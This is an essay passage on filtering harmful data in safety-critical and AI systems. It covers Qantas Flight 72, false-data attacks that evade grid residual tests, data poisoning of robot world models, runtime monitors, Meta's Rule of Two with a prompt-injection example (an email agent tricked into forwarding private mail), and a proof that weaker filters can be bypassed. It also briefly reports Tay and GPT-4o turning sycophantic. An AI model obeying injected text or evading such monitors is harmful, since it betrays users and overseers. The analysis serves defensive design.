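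The cost of a false rejection depends mostly on the fallback. Reading a second gauge might cost 10, while shutting down a plant might cost 50 or far more. A company that installs a better fallback can therefore use a stricter filter.

Estimating *p* is the hard part. If *p* were actually 0.2%, the left side would be only 2, and the controller should accept the reading in both cases. Past fault rates are a poor guide to *p* when someone may be attacking, because an attacker can choose the worst moment. The rule also assumes that the fallback does no harm when the reading is bad. If the last good value is out of date, the harm from using it belongs on the right side too.

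### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers was cruising from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to a sensor fault that got past a filter in the flight computers.

The filter handled readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the computers automatically push the nose down. The aircraft had three sensors, each connected to its own data unit. In simplified form, the ATSB describes the filter like this:

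1. Compare the three readings with their median, 25 times a second.
2. If sensors 1 and 2 are both close to the median, use their average.
3. If either is far from the median, use the last good value for the next 1.2 seconds.
4. If any sensor stays far from the median for more than one second, reject its unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
5. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the current average once without comparing it with the median, then return to normal.

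The designers had a good reason not to simply use the median. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, and in a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if sensor 1 was correct.

These rules could handle a single spike, a sudden jump in one sensor, or a reading that drifted steadily away. On Flight 72, however, one data unit began sending repeated false spikes marked as valid. The first spike started the 1.2-second wait and ended too soon for step 4 to apply. A second spike was present when the wait ended, and step 5 let it through. In Airbus's simulation of the event, the true angle was 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computers acted on an average of about 26.

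The flight control computers responded as though the aircraft were about to stall. It descended 650 feet, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on its pitch. The sudden movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, this time with a different computer in control. The aircraft had three main flight computers so that one could take over from another, but all three ran identical software. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for high-stakes engineering, faults shared by identical copies are also the main common-cause concern in digital control at nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs. The A330 had some of this diversity because each computer contained two channels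 with software from different teams, but both teams worked from the same specification.

Airbus first told crews to switch off a data unit that showed signs of this fault. That December, the crew of another Qantas A330 encountered the same fault and shut down the unit's air data after 28 seconds, with no effect on the flight controls. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the permanent repair, which removed the 1.2-second memory and added checks on whether the sensors agree. The new software also checks for oscillating readings and rejects the unit for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem.

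Airbus had designed this filter carefully and put it through peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. The accident was its only known failure of this kind in over 28 million flight hours. Aviation rules allow failures with less severe effects to happen more often, and the ATSB found that this one was within the limit for its category. The flaw was in how the computers stopped using their fallback, which is easy to overlook when designers focus mostly on detecting bad readings.

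Nobody was attacking the aircraft, and the filter had no learning component. An attacker would deliberately search for a pattern like this one, so a low rate of accidental failures is weak evidence that a filter is secure.

### Checking readings against a model

Sensors are easiest to compare with each other when they measure the same thing. In a power grid, meters measure the flow on many different lines, so operators compare each reading with an estimate from a model of the grid. The gap between the two is called a residual, and the check is called a residual test.

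Suppose a substation supplies two towns. Each town's line has a meter at both ends, and a fifth meter measures the total. Ignoring losses, the model has one rule, which is that the two flows add up to the total. Town A is using 60 megawatts and town B is using 40, but the total meter wrongly reads 130. The software finds the two flows that fit all five readings best, by minimising the squared gaps. These are 67.5 and 47.5:

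| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, near end | 60 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Town A, far end | 60 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Town B, near end | 40 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| Town B, far end | 40 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 130 | 115 | 15 |

The software then divides each gap by its usual size. If the meters normally have errors of about 1 megawatt, the total's gap is about 21 times its usual size, and the others are about 9 times theirs. All five look suspicious because one bad reading has skewed the whole estimate. The method in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) therefore removes only the reading with the largest ratio and then fits the model again. Here the new fit is 60 and 40, with no gaps. Instead of discarding the bad reading, the software can correct it by subtracting the estimated error of 30.

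*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) points out that this method assumes bad readings have large residuals, which is not always true. If both meters on town A's line read 90 and the total reads 130, all five readings fit a grid in which town A uses 90 megawatts. Every residual is zero, although three of the five readings are wrong.

This is a general limit of residual tests. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) writes the residuals as a fixed matrix multiplied by the errors. The rank of that matrix, which is the number of independent ways the residuals can vary, equals the number of meters minus the number of unknown flows. With five meters and two unknown flows, errors can vary in five independent ways but residuals in only three. Errors that are consistent with the model have no effect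 on the residuals.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because there is no gap to find. The operator needs another source of information, such as a call to town A's largest factory or a meter that doesn't share the others' fault. A residual test can also reject true readings if the model is wrong. If engineers connect a new line and nobody updates the model, correct readings will show large gaps.

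### Poisoned controllers and detectors

The A330's filter and the grid model stay the same until an engineer changes them. When a filter or controller learns from its inputs, bad data can also change what it treats as normal.

Anomaly detectors in industrial plants face an older form of this problem. They can learn what normal operation looks like from recent readings, which exposes them to the same slow drift as an agent's memory. Either an attacker or a sensor that is slowly wearing out could cause this drift.

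Newer research covers controllers that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the outcome of each possible action. A robot can use one to compare several movements before making any. Developers may update the world model with records from robots at work, which can introduce harmful data.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested in simulation how much damage this could do. They fine-tuned world models on 5,000 records of what happened after an action, and falsified the outcome in up to 10% of them. Average performance fell in all 12 tasks, by 4% to 25%.

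A residual test, which added up the gaps between the records and the original model's predictions over time, barely detected the attack. It scored 0.51 and 0.52 in two tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one of those tasks, it scored 0.86 against a cruder version of the attack. The subtler changes were harder to detect because they stayed close to the model's ordinary prediction errors. In a walking task, TRIM, a method that repeatedly drops the records with the largest errors, made the damage worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that it was discarding sound records.

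These results are close to the worst case. In the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and adding more clean records weakened the attack. The team measured a general drop in performance and didn't try to make a robot do something specific. In two of the tasks, random changes to the records did at least as much damage on average as the planned ones, so ordinary recording errors may also be a problem there.

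### Runtime assurance

Some bad data will get through any of these filters, so engineers also check what a controller is about to do. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simpler one when the system nears an unsafe state. Engineers have verified that the simpler controller keeps the system safe under stated conditions. *GURU* traces the idea to a 2001 design called Simplex and reports that it later spread to aircraft and spacecraft.

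*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller doesn't have to be as capable as the complex one. A learned controller might drive a van through heavy traffic, while its backup can only brake in a straight line. The backup is much easier to verify because it does so little.

The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the van still has room to stop. Suppose the van is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to hand over at least 50 metres before a stationary obstacle. If it hands over at 45 metres, the van will hit the obstacle even if the backup works perfectly. Handing over much earlier is safer but makes the van stop when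 it doesn't need to.

The monitor would brake the van at the same distance from the obstacle whether the controller was heading for it because of poisoned training data, a false reading or an ordinary bug. Filters that examine data don't have this advantage, since each depends on an assumption about what bad data looks like.

#### A test on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a recent use on a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, has a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It continually predicts whether the aircraft could still make this turn without breaking a limit, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of a permitted area. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gradually takes over by blending two commands:

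command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the pilot pulls up at 4 g, four times the force of gravity, and the backup turn needs 2 g. The aircraft receives a command of 3.5 g when λ is 0.25 and 2.2 g when λ is 0.9.

The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. In several tests, the pilot tried to fly past the altitude and area limits the team had set. The aircraft stayed inside them, and the pilot regained full control after turning away.

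Singletary and colleagues count every test as a success, though the measured g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and the real controls responded differently from the modeled ones. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails sometimes intervened earlier than necessary. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology, so independent tests would be valuable.

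The paper presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human and AI pilots, but these tests used only a human pilot. A pilot trying to break the rules is a demanding test, and the blending formula is the same whoever gives the commands. A learned controller could still produce rapid or strange sequences of commands that no human pilot would try.

#### What a safe controller can miss

A runtime monitor also depends on data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose internal map has lost an obstacle that is hidden from view. The map shows a clear path, and the planner may choose it. A monitor that uses the same map will also treat the path as clear. Wang and colleagues warn that components with shared data can fail together, so a monitor should have at least one sensor of its own.

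The stall protection system on Flight 72 was designed to override the pilots if they flew too close to a stall, and a false reading triggered it. Filtering a safety system's inputs is more important when the system can override its operators.

Runtime assurance also prevents only the states that someone has defined as unsafe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated cars that received faulty high-level commands, and found that vehicle-level safety checks alone did not keep the cars on their missions. A small trial with a learned controller led to the same conclusion. A car can avoid every collision and still drive to the wrong place. Similarly, a 10-milligram dose limit on a drug pump prevents larger overdoses, but the pump can still deliver 6 milligrams when the right dose is 2.

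## Whether the ability must be built in

A dose limit on a drug pump can't detect that 6 milligrams is wrong for a particular patient. One response is that a system trusted with such decisions needs its own ability to recognise and reject harmful data. The argument goes like this:

1. The system learns from sources that nobody vets.
2. Its actions can do serious harm.
3. People can't check each item in time.
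4. So the system must check for itself.

Each premise is true of some systems and false of others. The conclusion also requires that nothing except the system could do the checking, a premise the list omits.

### Testing the premises

An accounts agent has to read emails from strangers to do its job, and nobody can vet a web-sized training set by hand. In other cases, developers choose to use unvetted data. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have controlled what people could say to Tay and tested it on volunteers, as a university would. Vetting can also fail, because an intruder can take over a trusted source. Marshall and colleagues therefore advise engineers to assume that both their training data and its provider are compromised.

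Whether a system can do serious harm depends on what it is authorized to do. Tay could only offend people, but Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, thought the same weakness would matter far more in an educational tool or an autonomous weapon. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's study looked irreversible, so a developer could concentrate checks on a small share of actions.

The third premise is weaker than it seems. Scherer notes that Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, and that such a system may take in more data than people could sift through. But reading 100,000 tweets at five seconds each takes about 139 hours. Nine people working at once could have read every tweet before it went out during the 16 hours Tay was online, and Microsoft could have afforded them. Miller and colleagues consider human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard.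 They argue that it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public, and that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded.

This would have worked because the reviewers would have checked what Tay did, which is much less work than checking everything it read. Similarly, an accounts agent might read 500 emails to make 40 payments. The premise does hold for fast physical systems. The flight computers on the Qantas A330 compared their sensors 25 times a second, so no pilot could have approved each reading.

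Even there, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the A330's filter was ordinary software that learned nothing. "The system must check for itself" could refer to checks in several places:

| Where the check is | What it can examine | What can corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own parameters | Everything the model reads | Poisoned training data, or the text it is judging |
| A second model | The text, the proposed action, or both | Its own training data, or text it is too weak to understand |
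| Ordinary software around the tools | The proposed action and the source of each value | A missing label or a badly written rule |
| A person's approval | Whatever the software displays | Haste and habit |

Strictly, only the first of these is built in, though a company that buys a finished agent might reasonably count the first three.

### What developers owe the public

Miller and colleagues define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software is fixed when it is released, so somebody usually understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing after the tests are over, and its developers can't be confident about what it will do. Miller and colleagues conclude that these developers carry an extra burden of care, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They make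 four demands:

- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns.
- Governments should pass better laws, and something like the boards that review university experiments on people should review learning software that meets the public.
- Developers should be open about what nobody knows about the software.
- Developers should test more, filter more and wait longer before release than they would with ordinary software.

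None of these requires the software to do its own filtering. Miller and colleagues come closest in a separate remark about credibility. People on Twitter try to work out whether a speaker is credible, but Tay had no way to do so. Miller and colleagues suggest that Tay might have avoided learning offensive speech if Microsoft had programmed it to evaluate the people sending it messages.

Rating senders would probably have helped against obvious trolls. It is less reliable against fraud, because a thief who breaks into Harlow Timber's mailbox takes over the supplier's good reputation, while an honest new supplier has no reputation yet. It also conflicts with their own preference for artificial agents that are "boringly predictable". An agent that learns whom to trust has one more part that changes after release, and an attacker can spend months earning its trust. A fixed rule, such as taking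 bank details only from the company's supplier list, is more predictable and harder to manipulate.

Miller and colleagues' example of a better design is Candid, a social network whose software learned to score posts as positive or negative and withheld those beyond a cut-off. The software never posted in public, so a mistake mainly affected the person whose post it withheld. They suggest letting that person appeal and having developers use the borderline cases to guide the software's learning. Candid's software was safer than Tay largely because it had less authority.

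An agent that only saves notes may fall outside this definition of learning software, since its parameters stay fixed. The reasoning still applies, because its developer can't know which notes it will hold in six months or how they will affect what it does.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote *Bot authoring is not tool building* in the week of Tay's failure, in reply to a colleague who had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson answers that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Tay was a single finished bot that Microsoft had made and invited people to talk to. If Microsoft had released a kit for building bots and 4% of its users had built abusive ones, she writes, those users would deserve blame, though people might still discuss regulating the kit.

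Bryson accepts that a bot is an agent in the sense that it changes the world, but argues that moral responsibility is a much narrower category, which society can and should keep with people and companies. A built-in filter therefore doesn't shift blame to the agent. If an accounts agent pays a thief, its maker can't excuse itself by saying the agent should have noticed.

Her distinction between a tool and a finished product is harder to apply to modern agents. One company may train the model, another may connect it to a payment system, and a manager at a third may turn off approval for bills under £5,000. Miller and colleagues' account fits this case better because it also assigns responsibility to buyers and to anyone who trains or deploys the software.

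Scherer has some sympathy for designers. Rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so they are very hard to program in advance. Restricting what a system can learn may also keep it from learning good things. But he finds it even harder to put the blame mainly on the people a system learns from. Nobody may be able to trace where it learned something, thousands of people may each have contributed a little, and some of them may not have known that it was watching. The users whose ratings apparently made GPT-4o more sycophantic, for example, are hard to blame because they were sincere. Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption.

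Microsoft comes closest to demanding that something be built in. In a 2019 post, it says AI "must have built-in forensic capabilities" so that a company can show what its system did and defend it legally. Together with records of provenance, these capabilities would let engineers find out when a model made a decision, which data influenced it and whether that data was trustworthy. Microsoft describes this as an early form of intrusion detection, but engineers would be investigating a bad decision after it was made, and by then a payment may have left the account. The requirement is also hard to meet, because tracing a large model's behaviour to particular training data is still slow and unreliable. It is much easier to record which emails and notes an agent read before it made a payment.

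### Stopping learning or limiting authority

A developer can avoid some of the problem by freezing the model's parameters after release and changing them only through guarded updates. This prevents a hostile user's feedback from changing the parameters between updates. It does not protect against harmful data from the original training, live input or stored memory, and the model's knowledge goes out of date between updates.

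Limiting authority covers more cases, because it reduces the damage however the bad data got in. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs asked how to limit the "blast radius" when an AI system fails. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, said a filter at the moment of use is hard to build because it has to estimate how certain the model's answer is, and nobody knows the true range of cases the model is meant to represent. Where developers can't give assurance, he recommended auditing, with other possible measures such as sandboxing (running software in isolation) and recording any compromise.

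Filters have improved since then, but companies still need to restrict what agents can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. For example, an accounts agent's password might give it access to the whole payment system when the employee has only asked it to settle three invoices.

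#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this approach into a rule for developers to follow until they can reliably detect prompt injection. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

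Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could tell it to collect the user's private emails and forward them to an attacker. Removing any one property breaks this attack, but the user loses something each time:

| Property removed | How Email-Bot would then work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new |
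| B | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Replies to strangers while the user is busy |

The third design is probably the most useful for email. If a task requires all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. The accounts agent needs all three because it reads outside emails, has access to the payment system and sends money. Checking 40 payments a day at three minutes each would take a person two hours, which may be much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

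An agent can sometimes switch between designs during a session. Meta describes one that browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it accesses them. But the rule suits some uses poorly, such as background work, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Meta also concedes that people may approve actions without reading them, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or minor harms such as false information in an answer.

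Stored memory can undermine a rule that applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and saves a note. On Tuesday it can access private data and reads no web pages, but it loads the note. The agent then has all three properties, although each session seemed to have only two. To apply the rule correctly, the company would have to treat the note as untrustworthy input.

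Under the rule, a developer who removes property A still needs a filter to decide which inputs are trustworthy. In Meta's example, the company filters an internal programming agent's inputs by author, and human reviewers correct false alarms. Checking who wrote a document is easier than checking whether it is true, but a trusted colleague can be mistaken or have their account stolen.

CaMeL and runtime assurance apply the same idea more finely, by constraining individual actions without having to recognise harmful data. All these methods work best when a company can list the dangerous actions in advance, which may not be possible if the harmful action is an answer in plain English.

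### The proof that weaker filters can fail

Developers often use a second model to filter prompts and answers. It is usually much smaller than the main model, because a large filter would make every answer slower and more expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this arrangement can't guarantee safety.

Their main theorem covers filters that read a prompt before the model does. The filter has to let ordinary, harmless prompts through, and there must be plenty of variety among them. The theorem states that there are then models, and harmful prompts for those models, that no much faster filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. It depends on three assumptions:

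- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's parameters. Its developers may question the model while they train the filter, but only from outside.
- Certain mathematical puzzles take a minimum amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. This is a standard assumption in cryptography that nobody has proved.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, because the harm may depend on consequences that neither can work out in advance. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan for cutting costs that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

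Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that filters can't protect some models, and they acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system. The proof gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail in practice, and one that stops nearly all attacks is still worth having.

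Ball and colleagues reply that a guarantee for an outside filter would have to hold for every model, because the filter has no information about which kind it is protecting. One counterexample is enough to refute such a guarantee. They also point to cases where a theoretical weakness later became a real one. People had considered a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network an unlikely edge case, but in 2016 an attacker used it to steal over $60 million. Both replies are good reasons not to promise perfect filtering, but neither shows that filters are useless.

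The theorem also has limited relevance to harmful data in general. It concerns prompts that make a model do something forbidden, which are hard to filter because the filter has less computing power than the model. An email with a false account number for Harlow Timber doesn't rely on that difference. Even a filter as powerful as the model would need outside information to determine whether the supplier had changed banks.

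*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, concludes that auditors should have access to models' internals and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The proof supports the first conclusion fairly well, since it assumes that the filter can't see those internals. The second goes further than the proof, which shows that a much weaker filter can't guarantee safety but leaves open whether an equally strong one could. The 2025 version raises the question of who would align a filter as powerful as the model.

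In that version, Ball and colleagues also argue that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to have a trustworthy AI without goals of its own watch over a more dangerous one. If the guard has to be as intelligent as the system it watches, Ball and colleagues ask, why not use only the guard? One possible answer is that the two have different jobs. An AI that only explains and predicts might judge payments well without being set up to make any. But if Ball and colleagues are right, their argument is the strongest one for building judgment into the model, where it has the model's full intelligence and access to its internals.

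### Why a judge inside the model is exposed

When a model filters its own data, bad data it has already learned from can distort both its answers and its standard for judging new data. For example, after twenty copies of the false record, the delivery-time model predicts about 55 minutes for a 10-kilometre trip. Suppose it now rejects any record more than 10 minutes from its prediction. It would accept the false record of 60 minutes, which is only 5 minutes away, and reject a true record of 20 minutes, which is 35 minutes away.

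Live input creates a similar problem, because an email can influence whether the model trusts it. Training reduces this risk, but Ball and colleagues note that safeguards inside commercial models have also failed against attacks that their work inspired.

A separate judge avoids some of this exposure if it doesn't share the model's flaws. A second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, just as the A330's main computers shared a flaw. The judge also needs information that the sender of the data can't change, such as the company's supplier list. A simple program with that list can catch a false account number that a much more capable model without it would miss.

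The case for building judgment into the model is stronger for prompts that try to trick it into helping with something dangerous. There may be no list to check these prompts against, so whatever judges them has to understand them. It makes sense to train the model to refuse such requests even if other filters surround it, since a disguised request may get past them.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

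Every filter applies somebody's definition of harm. Shafi Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that she did not know what it meant to align AI with human values, "since human values seem to be a moving target". Marshall and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem. They tell engineers to ask, as part of a security review, how their product would handle data that is properly formatted but plainly biased, such as data from trolls, but they leave the answer to the engineers.

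Some data can be checked against facts. Harlow Timber, the supplier, knows whether it has a new account. It is harder to judge whether a joke is offensive, or whether an encouraging answer is kind or sycophantic. Users of GPT-4o seem to have preferred answers that OpenAI later judged harmful, so asking them wouldn't have settled the question.

The location of a filter affects who decides what counts as harmful. If the definition is trained into the model, the developer decides for every customer, and a vaccine laboratory may find that its model lacks ordinary virology. Separate filtering software lets each customer choose its own rules, though some may choose careless ones. A company could reasonably leave the limits on weapons knowledge to the developer and set its own rules for payments.

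The people a filter harms may have no say under either arrangement. If an agent wrongly rejects Harlow Timber's new bank details, the supplier goes unpaid, even though it never bought the agent or agreed to its rules. Miller and colleagues' idea of an appeal would help, as long as the supplier finds out why it wasn't paid and can reach someone who can correct the record.

### What the law requires

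The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this.

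Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such a feedback loop can change the data a model receives, so that the data no longer resembles what the model was trained on. Suppose the delivery-time model overestimates how long trips to one village take, and the company stops accepting orders from there. The model then receives no more records from the village, so nothing corrects the mistake. A filter on incoming data wouldn't help, because all the records that do arrive are accurate. The company would have to send a van to the village occasionally to learn how long the trips actually take.

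The article requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning attacks. Preventing and detecting poisoned data will often involve a filter, but the article doesn't specify where the filter should be or how it should work. A developer could also rely partly on vetted sources or on reverting to an earlier model. The law therefore requires a result and suitable measures for achieving it, but leaves the design to the developer.

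The wording leaves some doubt about how the article applies to cases in which the system works as designed. The general rule on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a hostile user who rates answers dishonestly is authorised to rate them. The article's mention of data poisoning probably covers that user, but sincere ratings that make a model worse would have to fall under the rules on errors and feedback loops. It is also unclear whether an agent with fixed parameters "continues to learn" when it saves notes.

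These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028, though *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists machinery as a special case. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards. Until those are published, developers have little detail on what counts as "appropriate".

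A floodgate controller might count as high-risk because it is part of critical infrastructure, and a drug pump might be covered as a medical device. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside these categories, so Article 15 may not apply to it, even if it moves large sums.

In the United States, the rules for medical devices handle learning by requiring changes to be approved in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for certain later changes when it approves the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

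For example, the maker of a warfarin-dosing program might get approval to retrain it each year on records from new hospitals, as long as its error on a fixed set of patients doesn't rise. The maker could then release those updates without a new review. Extending the program to children would need a new review if the plan didn't cover it. Under the guidance, the protocol should explain how the maker will manage its data, which may well include filtering it. The filter can be part of the maker's own process rather than the device. A program whose changes depended entirely on incoming data would be hard to approve this way, because its maker couldn't describe the changes in advance.

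Official guidance on AI data security is more specific about filtering but is not binding. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies advised organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, use digital signatures to detect tampering, and screen data for anomalies before training. Organisations can do all of this outside the model. A valid signature proves who sent a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record can still contain a supplier's honest mistake.

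In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published joint principles for using AI in industrial control. They advise operators to keep people involved in decisions and to plan for the AI's failure with fail-safe mechanisms. An operator could follow these principles with a floodgate controller that cannot judge its own data, as long as an engineer can take over and the gate has a safe response when the readings stop making sense.
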